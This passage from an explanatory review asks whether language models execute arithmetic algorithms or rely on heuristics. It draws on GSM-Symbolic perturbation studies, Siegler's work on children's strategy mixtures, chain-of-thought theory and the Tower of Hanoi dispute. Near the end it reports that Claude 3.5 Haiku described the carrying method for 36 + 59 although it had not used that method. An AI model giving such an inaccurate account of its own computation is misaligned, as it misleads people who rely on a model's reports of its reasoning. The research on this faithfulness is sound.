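| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results of changing only the names and numbers in problems are weak evidence for this, because the change had little or no effect on the best models of the time.

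The change in accuracy is also less certain than it first seemed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. The change was statistically significant in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers on average, and allowing for this removed the significance in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their own results would not be significant under a different set of statistical assumptions.

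Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote Python code and left the calculation to the computer, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For Gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the examples listed all the known quantities first, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of them. Only two models were left with no explanation other than learned patterns. The researchers regard these diagnoses as hypotheses that need to be tested by looking inside the models.

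Some small models still have the original weakness. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three open models with four to eight billion parameters all scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Changes to the questions now affect stronger models much less. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 tests from the same 100 questions. o4-mini scored 0.98 on the original questions and 0.97 on the reworded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 and 0.92. The scores give more weight to questions with larger changes. Both models date from 2025, so they are not the strongest models of 2026.

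### Irrelevant details

The largest drops in accuracy in the original study came from adding irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

A heuristic that turns "but five were smaller" into a subtraction would explain this answer, and so would a mistaken assumption that every number in a school problem has a purpose. In that case, the model would have misread the question but could still have applied an exact procedure correctly to the wrong equation, so the wrong total doesn't show how it added.

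In Golsefid's tests, irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they lowered the score of the older GPT-4o-mini from 0.89 to 0.68. Her sentences differed from the misleading details in GSM-Symbolic, so her tests follow up on that work without repeating it.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a cleaner version of the test, which keeps the number of necessary deductions at four while adding irrelevant rules to the prompt. Several open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, got every answer right with 128 irrelevant rules, but DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model trained to reason, fell to 65% accuracy with 64. The content of the extra text also seems to matter. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate and used more tokens as the irrelevant material became more similar to the question.

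Other kinds of failure can look similar without being evidence of heuristics. When Golsefid gave the models questions with an impossible premise, three of the four flagged the problem only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. A pocket calculator, which runs an exact algorithm, would also calculate an answer without flagging the problem.

Low scores sometimes have causes other than poor reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to competition mathematics problems. Leading closed models mostly handled the changes, while open models often did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the closed models, with an average drop of 52%. The paper attributes this drop to the model mistaking strange-looking text for an attack.

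### Longer problems

Declining accuracy on longer problems may be the weakest of these signs, because almost any imperfect method produces it. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it solves 90% of ten-step problems and 37% of hundred-step problems. People who add in columns also make more mistakes on longer sums.

The shape of the decline adds a little information. If the chance of error were the same at every step, each extra step would multiply accuracy by the same factor. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster than this as they added conditions to the questions. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 84% with one condition removed to 79%, 68% and 42%, so the ratio between successive scores fell from 0.94 to 0.86 to 0.61.

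In GSM-Symbolic, models' accuracy on maths word problems fell at an accelerating rate as conditions were added, which the paper regards as consistent with pattern matching. However, one extra condition can add several steps, and the new steps can be harder than the old ones. For example, one added condition was a 25% discount that applied only if the bill exceeded $10. A model using an exact method could produce the same curve if its error rate varied from step to step. o1-preview also showed no such decline, scoring 94% both with one condition removed and with two added.

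The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces arithmetic errors to limited numerical precision as well as to heuristics. Similarly, at least one of the taxi models that got lost after detours had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position on it.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even a lack of errors doesn't prove that a model uses an algorithm. A table of answers to every subtraction between 0 and 300 would make no mistakes in that range. A large enough bag of heuristics could do equally well, and Llama3-70B gets 99% of these problems right with neurons that mostly match heuristic patterns.

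Random testing can also miss rare failures. If a model solves 1,000 randomly chosen subtractions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In a range with 45,451 problems, that would be about 136 failures, and they might all occur where the same few rules conflict.

Success on larger numbers helps rule out a table or a set of rules with a limited range. But failure doesn't rule out an algorithm, since a transformer can follow an exact method and have too few layers to finish it. Success in several formats doesn't show that a model uses an algorithm either, because Llama3-8B uses many of the same heuristic neurons for equations, word problems and code.

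### Tests that separate the explanations

Questions are most informative when the competing explanations predict different answers. The questions also need to be equally difficult, because otherwise an exact method carried out imprecisely could explain the result. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, for example, is much more useful when paired with a second question that swaps the units.

| Question | Correct answer | Larger number | Larger unit |
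|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm or 1.2 m? | 1.2 m | 110 cm | 1.2 m |
| 1.1 m or 120 cm? | 120 cm | 120 cm | 1.1 m |

Both questions involve the same two lengths and require a conversion. A model that converts imprecisely should do about equally well on each. A model that favours larger numbers should tend to fail the first and pass the second, while one that favours larger units should tend to do the opposite. Testing many such pairs would show whether near-ties are difficult because the lengths are close or because the cues conflict.

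Repeated attempts can help distinguish random slips from systematic errors. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems on the first try. If the first model has an even chance on every problem, it will solve nearly all of them at least once in 32 attempts. If the second always solves the same half, more attempts won't help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at additions and multiplications in bases 7 and 10. They found that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they eventually solved. But a systematic error can still come from a faulty algorithm.

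Predicting the exact wrong answer is therefore more informative than predicting a low score. On 226 − 68, forgetting to reduce the tens column after a borrow gives 168, while a failed last-digit rule could give 157 or 159. The prediction has to come before the test, because with enough possible rules someone can explain almost any mistake afterwards. It should cover many problems, since the bag of heuristics in the earlier subtraction example could also produce 168.

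The strongest design pairs a behavioural prediction with an intervention on the same questions, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. Llama's errors on sums above 12 suggested that it added ordinary numbers first, but they would also fit a model that moves around a circle of months and tends to make mistakes when it passes December. The patching experiment favoured the first explanation, because the model usually gave the ordinary sum.

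## What does research on human arithmetic show about mixtures of strategies?

Psychologists who study how children add have a similar problem, because they see the answer but not the method. In the 1960s they began to infer the method from how long each answer took. In *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, first graders solved simple additions on three days, and on the last two the researchers asked them to answer as quickly as possible. The children made too few mistakes to analyze, so the researchers compared their response times with the times expected from counting procedures.

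Different ways of counting take different numbers of steps.

| Problem | Count everything from one | Count on from the first number | Count on from the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 + 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, tested several models of this kind on first graders. The one that became standard, after a 1972 paper by Groen and Parkman, was counting on from the larger number. Psychologists call it the min model, because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers m and n:

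time = a + b × min(m, n)

Here b is the time per count and a is the time for everything else. The formula fitted data from both groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special schools. For about 15 years, most researchers accepted that first and second graders add this way.

### Several strategies in the same child

Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, summarises his 1987 study, which overturned this view. He timed kindergarteners, first graders and second graders on simple additions, as earlier researchers had done, but he also asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, response times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children reported five approaches, and most children reported at least three. They said they had counted on from the larger number on only 36% of trials. On the others,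 they used approaches such as counting from one, remembering the answer or splitting the problem into easier ones.

To check these reports, Siegler divided the response times by reported strategy. When children said they had counted on from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variation in times, more than it had in the combined data. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%. The difference would not have been so clear if the reports had been unrelated to what the children did.

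A simple calculation shows how the average could mislead. Suppose a child counts on from the larger number on 36% of trials, which takes two seconds plus one second per count. On all other trials, the child takes three seconds whatever the numbers are. The average time is then

0.36 × (2 + min) + 0.64 × 3 = 2.64 + 0.36 × min

This is a perfect straight line, although nearly two thirds of the trials involved no counting on. Anyone who assumed a single procedure would also overestimate the child's counting speed, at almost three counts per second instead of one.

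Groen and Parkman had already used similar reasoning about adults. They proposed that adults remember most answers but sometimes have to count when they can't remember, which makes average times rise with the size of the numbers. Few people looked for a mixture of strategies in children because the min model fitted children's times well enough.

### How a child might choose

In 1984, Siegler and Shrager proposed a model of what determines which strategy a child uses, and ran it as a computer simulation. The model stores a strength of association between each problem and its possible answers, including wrong ones. In Siegler's example, the association between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00. The strengths for 3 + 5 are spread over several answers, and none stands out.

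In the original version, the simulation first tries to remember the answer:

1. It sets a confidence threshold and a limit on the number of attempts.
2. It draws an answer at random, with a probability proportional to the answer's strength.
3. If that strength exceeds the threshold, it gives the answer. Otherwise it tries again, up to the limit.
4. If no attempt succeeds, it uses a slower fallback, such as counting "6, 7, 8".

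Suppose the strengths for 3 + 5 are 0.30 for 8, 0.25 for 7, 0.20 for 9, 0.15 for 6 and 0.10 for 5, and that the simulation can make two attempts. With a threshold of 0.28, only 8 is strong enough. Each attempt fails 70% of the time, so both fail 49% of the time, and then the simulation has to count. With a lower threshold, it counts less often but accepts some wrong answers.

| Problem | Threshold | Remembers correctly | Remembers wrongly | Counts |
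|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 0.28 or 0.22 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 + 5 | 0.28 | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| 3 + 5 | 0.22 | 44% | 36% | 20% |

The same rule therefore produces different mixtures for different problems. Children's choices also vary with the problem. A Macmillan textbook reports, from Siegler's data, that four- and five-year-olds usually remembered the answer to easy problems such as 2 + 2, and usually counted or used another visible strategy on difficult ones such as 4 + 3.

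The more general 1988 version of the simulation no longer has to try remembering the answer first. It chooses among all its strategies according to how fast and accurate each has been, both on that problem and overall. This explains why young children count on from the larger number much more often for 9 + 1 than for 5 + 5, which the min model can't explain. Counting on takes one step instead of ten for 9 + 1, and five instead of ten for 5 + 5. But each step is slower and more error-prone for a young child than a step in counting from one, so for 5 + 5 the advantage can disappear.

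The simulation also learns, because every answer it gives strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. Accurate counting therefore builds a strong memory of the right answer and eventually makes counting unnecessary, while mistakes strengthen the links to wrong answers. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36. According to Siegler, children make the same kinds of mistake when they answer from memory, and adults make them under time pressure. So the form of a mistake can reflect how someone once learned the answer rather than how they just produced it.

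### Overlapping waves

Siegler's findings also changed the account of how children develop. In Science News' *Learning in Waves*, he argues that closer inspection shows children using several strategies at any one time, with each gradually becoming more or less common, a pattern he calls overlapping waves. Earlier researchers had described separate stages, in which children count at one age and remember at the next. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) reports statistical support for overlapping waves in multiplication.

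Siegler and Jenkins studied how children discover a new strategy by giving addition problems to four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count on from the larger number. Over about 30 sessions, the researchers filmed the children and asked after each problem how they had solved it. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy. The researchers then introduced problems such as 2 + 23, which are very hard to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, use of the new strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting, and the children kept using it when easier problems returned.

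The films also showed that self-reports can be wrong. Some children said they had counted from one although the researchers had heard them start at the larger number. Siegler's case for mixtures is still convincing because response times supported the reports.

People can keep using several arithmetic strategies as they gain experience. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies among third and fifth graders for sums such as 34 + 68, and individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders. Adults mix strategies even on single-digit sums. LeFevre and colleagues reported in 1996 that adults sometimes count or split up a problem, for example by solving 6 + 9 as 6 + 10 − 1. They do this more often when the numbers are large, which helps explain why larger sums take longer on average. Weaker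 memories for larger sums could also contribute, and researchers can't use average times alone to separate the two causes.

### One faulty procedure behind many wrong answers

Research on written arithmetic seems to point the other way. Brown and Burton showed in 1978 that many children whose subtraction looks careless are consistently following a slightly wrong procedure. They called such faults bugs, as in computer programs.

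*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors in arithmetic were random. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and ignored the units digit. From the right, his columns added up to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

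A bug predicts which problems a child will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of a child who borrows across a zero without changing the zero to a nine. On 305 − 117, the child takes 1 from the 3 and gets 15 − 7 = 8 in the units column. The tens column still holds a zero, so the child borrows from the hundreds again and gets 10 − 1 = 9. The hundreds column now holds 1 − 1, so the child answers 98 instead of 188. The same child gets the right answer, 198, on 315 − 117 because there is no zero to borrow across. A computer program that searched for such patterns in the work of thousands of pupils found 76 bugs in subtraction.

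### Telling a faulty procedure from a mixture

With a long enough list of possible bugs, one could explain almost any single wrong answer. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) therefore accept a bug only if it reproduces a child's answers on an entire test. They treat occasional mistakes such as 7 − 3 = 5 separately, as slips that even experts make.

But bugs turned out to be unstable. A child could show one bug on Monday and another on Wednesday, or switch bugs in the middle of a test, which looks like a mixture of procedures. Brown and VanLehn proposed that the child has one incomplete procedure and improvises when stuck. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced From Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) gives the example of a child who has not learned to borrow from zero and has to solve 305 − 109. The child needs to borrow from the tens column, but the digit there is zero.

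| What the child does when stuck | Answer |
|---|---|
| Skips the step and takes 1 from nowhere | 206 |
| Takes 1 from the hundreds instead | 106 |
| Correct method | 196 |

A child who alternates between these repairs has one procedure with a gap in it, though the child seems to have two. Under the theory, bugs can replace each other only if they are repairs for the same gap. Unrelated errors would count as noise or as a different fault. VanLehn reports that the theory predicted this kind of switching before anyone had observed it.

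The theory generated only 22 of the 89 bugs known in 1980. Adding nine conditions under which a child might get stuck raised the number to 43, but Brown and VanLehn left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have used mixtures of strategies, but a failed diagnosis doesn't show that they did.

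Even a complete record of what a child writes may fit more than one procedure. To borrow across several zeros, a child could apply one borrowing rule repeatedly, with each borrow leading to another. Or the child could move left, adding ten to every zero, and then move right again, subtracting one from each. Both methods produce the same marks in the same order. VanLehn favours the first method because of how he thinks children learn. It requires only one new either-or choice, and he thinks children learn at most one per lesson.

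A child can use a mixture of strategies and also follow a faulty procedure, because the two concern different parts of the task. The procedure for written subtraction specifies the order of the columns but not how to find 15 − 7. The boy who wrote down his carries solved 17 + 8 correctly, and Brown and colleagues suspect that he counted up from 17 on his fingers. A description of his arithmetic would therefore need a faulty procedure for longer sums, another method for short ones, and a rule for when he used each.

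### What carries over to language models

The min model fitted children's average solution times even though children often used other methods. Similarly, a circuit can have high average faithfulness over thousands of subtractions even if the model uses other parts for some of them. Researchers can check for this by scoring problems individually and looking for groups on which the explanation fails. They should also expect switches between methods to follow a pattern, such as one based on the length of the numbers, and should try to predict the switches on new problems. Children's choice of method depends on the child as well as the problem, so Rhodes, Lukowski and colleagues estimate both effects together in *Individual Differences in Addition Strategy Choice*. The equivalent for models is to compare several networks, because networks with the same design can learn different methods from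 different starting weights.

The strategies in Siegler's studies differ from the heuristics in a language model. A child normally uses one strategy per trial, and that strategy can produce the whole answer. Counting on from the larger number is itself a compact algorithm, because it is short and works for any two whole numbers. In a language model, a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 can't solve 226 − 68 alone, and it acts in the same forward pass as neurons that favour answers in a particular range. Siegler's main technique, sorting trials by strategy, therefore can't separate these heuristics. Repeating the question doesn't help either. Although a child may count one day and remember the answer the next, a model with fixed weights gives essentially the same scores to the possible next tokens each time it receives the same prompt.

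Researchers can instead switch off parts of the model. A child who forgets that 3 + 5 is 8 can still find the answer by counting. Similarly, a model with a second complete method should still solve problems after losing the first, but Pythia-6.9B did not when Nikankin and colleagues removed some of its heuristic neurons.

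## Does writing out the steps let a model run an algorithm?

A child who can't multiply 983 by 43 mentally can do it on paper. A language model can also write down intermediate results and read them back later, because each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Researchers call this written work a chain of thought. It means a long calculation doesn't have to fit into one pass through the model's fixed number of layers, because each pass only has to work out the next small piece.

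### 983 × 43 in one pass and on paper

The exact answer depends on six products of single digits. The table sorts them by the column of the answer they belong to.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tens | 8 × 3 + 3 × 4 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 3 + 8 × 4 | 3 | 62 | 2 |
| Thousands | 9 × 4 | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

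Suppose a model writes 42,269 straight away, one digit per token. None of the products or carries appears in the text, so each pass has to compute everything its digit depends on. The first digit, 4, is easy because any estimate between 40,000 and 49,999 gives it. The last digit, 9, requires only 3 × 3. Heuristics for rough size and last digits, like those Claude uses in addition, work for these two digits. The hundreds digit is harder because it depends on five of the six products, and a single pass has to combine all five.

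On paper, the same problem takes eleven small steps.

| Part | Small steps | Written result |
|---|---|---|
| 983 × 3 | 3 × 3 = 9; 8 × 3 = 24; 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 | 2,949 |
| 983 × 40 | 3 × 4 = 12; 8 × 4 + 1 = 33; 9 × 4 + 3 = 39 | 39,320 |
| Sum | 9 + 0 = 9; 4 + 2 = 6; 9 + 3 = 12; 2 + 9 + 1 = 12; 3 + 1 = 4 | 42,269 |

*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides long multiplication into small steps: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, picking out a digit, and placing a digit at the left of a number. The carry is never more than 8, so a table of 900 entries (ten digits by ten digits by nine carries) covers every case of multiplying two digits and adding the carry, for numbers of any length. A network could store those entries as 900 narrow rules and still follow an exact procedure, but it would also have to find the right digits to read and choose the right step to do next.

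Writing out the steps helps only if each step is small enough for the model to do. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40. It could multiply the digits and count the zeros, but the format required it to add all the products at once, and it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Larger models can also make mistakes when adding the products. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B found the correct partial products of 62 × 79, 558 and 4,340, but wrote their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

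### How much power a written step adds

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, which probably excludes long shuffles of five cups. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved similar limits for evaluating expressions with brackets and for solving systems of linear equations. Both tasks used arithmetic modulo a prime, so every number fits in one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve these problems at every length, even if the network's width grows polynomially with the length of the problem.

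A small network can evaluate expressions and solve equations if it writes out its steps. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer network for expressions and a four-layer one for equations, and neither has to become wider as the problem grows. In each line, the network performs one operation and copies the rest. For example, working modulo 11, it rewrites 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 as 2 × 7 − 5, then 3 − 5, then 9. The attention heads copy earlier items, and the MLPs multiply, choose between cases and look up entries in tables.

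Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with about t(n) written steps, where n is the length of the input. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE(t(n) + log n) contains those it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. A language model that writes t(n) steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, but it can't solve problems that require much more than t(n) + log n cells of memory.

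| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need about log n cells of memory |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, including tracking five cups |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a few steps add so little. If each step is a single bit, ten steps have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and a shallow circuit could check all of them at once. But with T steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T logic gates. Each step computes one gate: attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the MLP combines them, and the network writes the result as the next token.

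This theorem doesn't imply that the network's method is compact. The network's position vectors have to store the whole circuit, and a circuit can be a long list of gates with no short description. Inputs of different lengths also need different networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is closer to the usual idea of an algorithm, because a Turing machine applies one fixed set of rules to inputs of every length. But they had to assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling vectors.

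Both groups that ran experiments found large gains from written steps. Feng and colleagues' models mostly scored below 60% when they answered directly, but when they wrote out the steps, they learned whole solutions that also worked on longer problems. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects. Without steps, accuracy was about 20%, no better than guessing. Some models received the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but couldn't read them back, and they didn't solve the task well either, so the benefit came from reading the steps and not only from the extra information in training.

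Multiplication lies within TC⁰, so in principle a wide enough transformer with a fixed number of layers could multiply numbers of any length without writing out the steps. The theory therefore doesn't explain why models do it poorly.

### Learning to multiply without writing

Researchers knew before these proofs that writing out the steps helps. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which made them much better at long addition and at predicting what a program would do. *Faith and Fate* (2023) reached more pessimistic conclusions. It covered multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem, and analysed mathematically how errors accumulate when a model repeats an imperfect step. Merrill and Sabharwal cite its finding that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps.

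Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internal workings of small models to find out why they fail at multiplication. They trained two transformers, each with two layers of four attention heads, to multiply four-digit numbers written with the units first. The standard model saw only problems and answers. The step-trained model also saw written steps at first, but the researchers removed eight tokens from the steps at each stage until none were left. The step-trained model then solved every test problem without writing any steps. The standard model got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the answers, and a 12-layer version of it did no better.

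The standard model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit, then the third-lowest. It never learned the other four. One would expect this from a model with rules for last digits and rough size but no method for the middle columns.

The step-trained model has such a method. Each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number, and the model stores information about these pairs at different positions in the text. Before the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads collect the pairs for that column. Bai and colleagues could read each column's total (such as the 62 in the hundreds column of 983 × 43) much more accurately from this model than from the standard one.

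It also represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, as larger models do with whole numbers. These waves fit its final vectors with a median R² of 0.99. Patterns without structure would still score about 0.56, because five wave terms can account for five of the nine ways a pattern over ten digits can vary.

Bai and colleagues then trained a third model without written steps but with an extra task, predicting the total for each column. It reached 99% accuracy. Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the difficulty is learning the method through ordinary training. But the researchers supplied part of the algorithm, because the extra task specified which intermediate results to compute. They also tested only four-digit numbers, so the model may not have a method for longer ones.

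*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the problem is usually laid out. Writing the numbers on a single line can put digits that must be combined far apart. If they are arranged on a two-dimensional grid instead, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the calculation.

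### The dispute over long puzzles

If written steps let a model run an algorithm, it should be able to keep going for hundreds of steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four puzzles. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

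Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of different sizes. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. When the prompt included the solution algorithm, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models can't reliably follow the steps of an algorithm.

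Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that much of the collapse came from the experiment's design. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out solutions for more than about 12 disks. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which people cross in a small boat, had no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

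Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that the models already failed at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit. With eight disks, the first error came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the models failed before reaching the limit, but suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. Such a misjudgment can't explain an illegal move near the start of a solution.

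The successful programs show that the models could state a compact algorithm, though they may have remembered it, since programs for this puzzle are common online. Carrying out the algorithm is a separate ability. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant chance of error on each move makes accuracy appear to collapse as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Solved if each move is 99.5% reliable | Solved if each move is 99.9% reliable |
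|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Its version of the puzzle labelled the disks randomly, which made memorised solutions useless, and asked for only the first c moves. As c increased, accuracy fell along the curve that the paper predicts from many small random errors. Such errors also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, since a model can still make them when it has the right steps.

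Random slips don't explain all the failures, however. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, which would mean that familiarity affects the model's choice of moves. River Crossing also has more options at each step, so a model has to search for a solution, while Hanoi only requires repeating a rule.

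### How long can a model keep going?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution on its own. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many words, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the corresponding numbers. The models had all the necessary facts and didn't have to plan. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the length at which it succeeds half the time is

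H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is 69 steps for p = 99%, 693 for 99.9% and 6,931 for 99.99%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. The table shows how many steps models could complete in one reply with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
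| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. In theory, adding a list of numbers doesn't require a long chain of steps, so the poor results when models don't write out the steps reflect what they have learned rather than a proven limit.

Sinha and colleagues also found that a model's earlier errors can cause later ones. In a version of the task with many turns, they replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Models that answered directly, including larger ones, then made more mistakes on later turns. One likely reason is that training rewards a model for continuing the pattern in its input, even when that pattern is a series of mistakes. Models trained to reason did not have this problem. They don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

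In tests published in 2026, models still become less accurate as problems get longer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of 5 and 95 steps. Between those lengths, the share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by less than 3 percentage points for one model and by 57 for another, nearly always because models stopped too soon. Even among replies with the right number of steps, only 37% had every step correct. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested addition of numbers with up to 100 digits. The accuracy of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and only a version of Gemini that could run code avoided the decline. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzle tests to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and also attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to compounding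 errors. All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the lengths at which accuracy falls are probably out of date.

Breaking up the work and checking it can make such errors extremely rare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system queries a model several times for each move and takes a vote. Suppose each reply is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and the first answer to get three votes wins. The vote then goes wrong at most about once in 100 million moves. Real errors aren't fully independent, so the system also discards suspicious replies. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that models need to break long puzzles into parts to solve them reliably. In the million-step system, ordinary software organises the calls and counts the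 votes, so part of the algorithm runs outside the model.

### Is the text the real computation?

A written procedure explains an answer only if the model used it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the carrying method, which it had not used. A likely reason is that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add by predicting answers. It also gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

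Steps written before the answer can affect it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a chain of thought can serve as a log of a system's reasoning only if the system reasons with it. The theory helps to identify such cases. A model can add 36 and 59 in one pass, so it may not use written steps for that sum. If a task is too long for one pass, something in the text must carry intermediate results, though the model need not use that text in the way a reader would understand it. Li and colleagues mention an older experiment in which models wrote only dots before answering. The dots gave the models extra passes but no results to read back, and the models did no better than when they answered directly.

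Researchers can also change the written steps a model works from. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes an experiment in which three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B finished addition problems using steps written by one another. All three were most accurate with steps from the final version, and their accuracy was about equal when they were given the same steps. Later training had therefore mainly improved the steps the model wrote.

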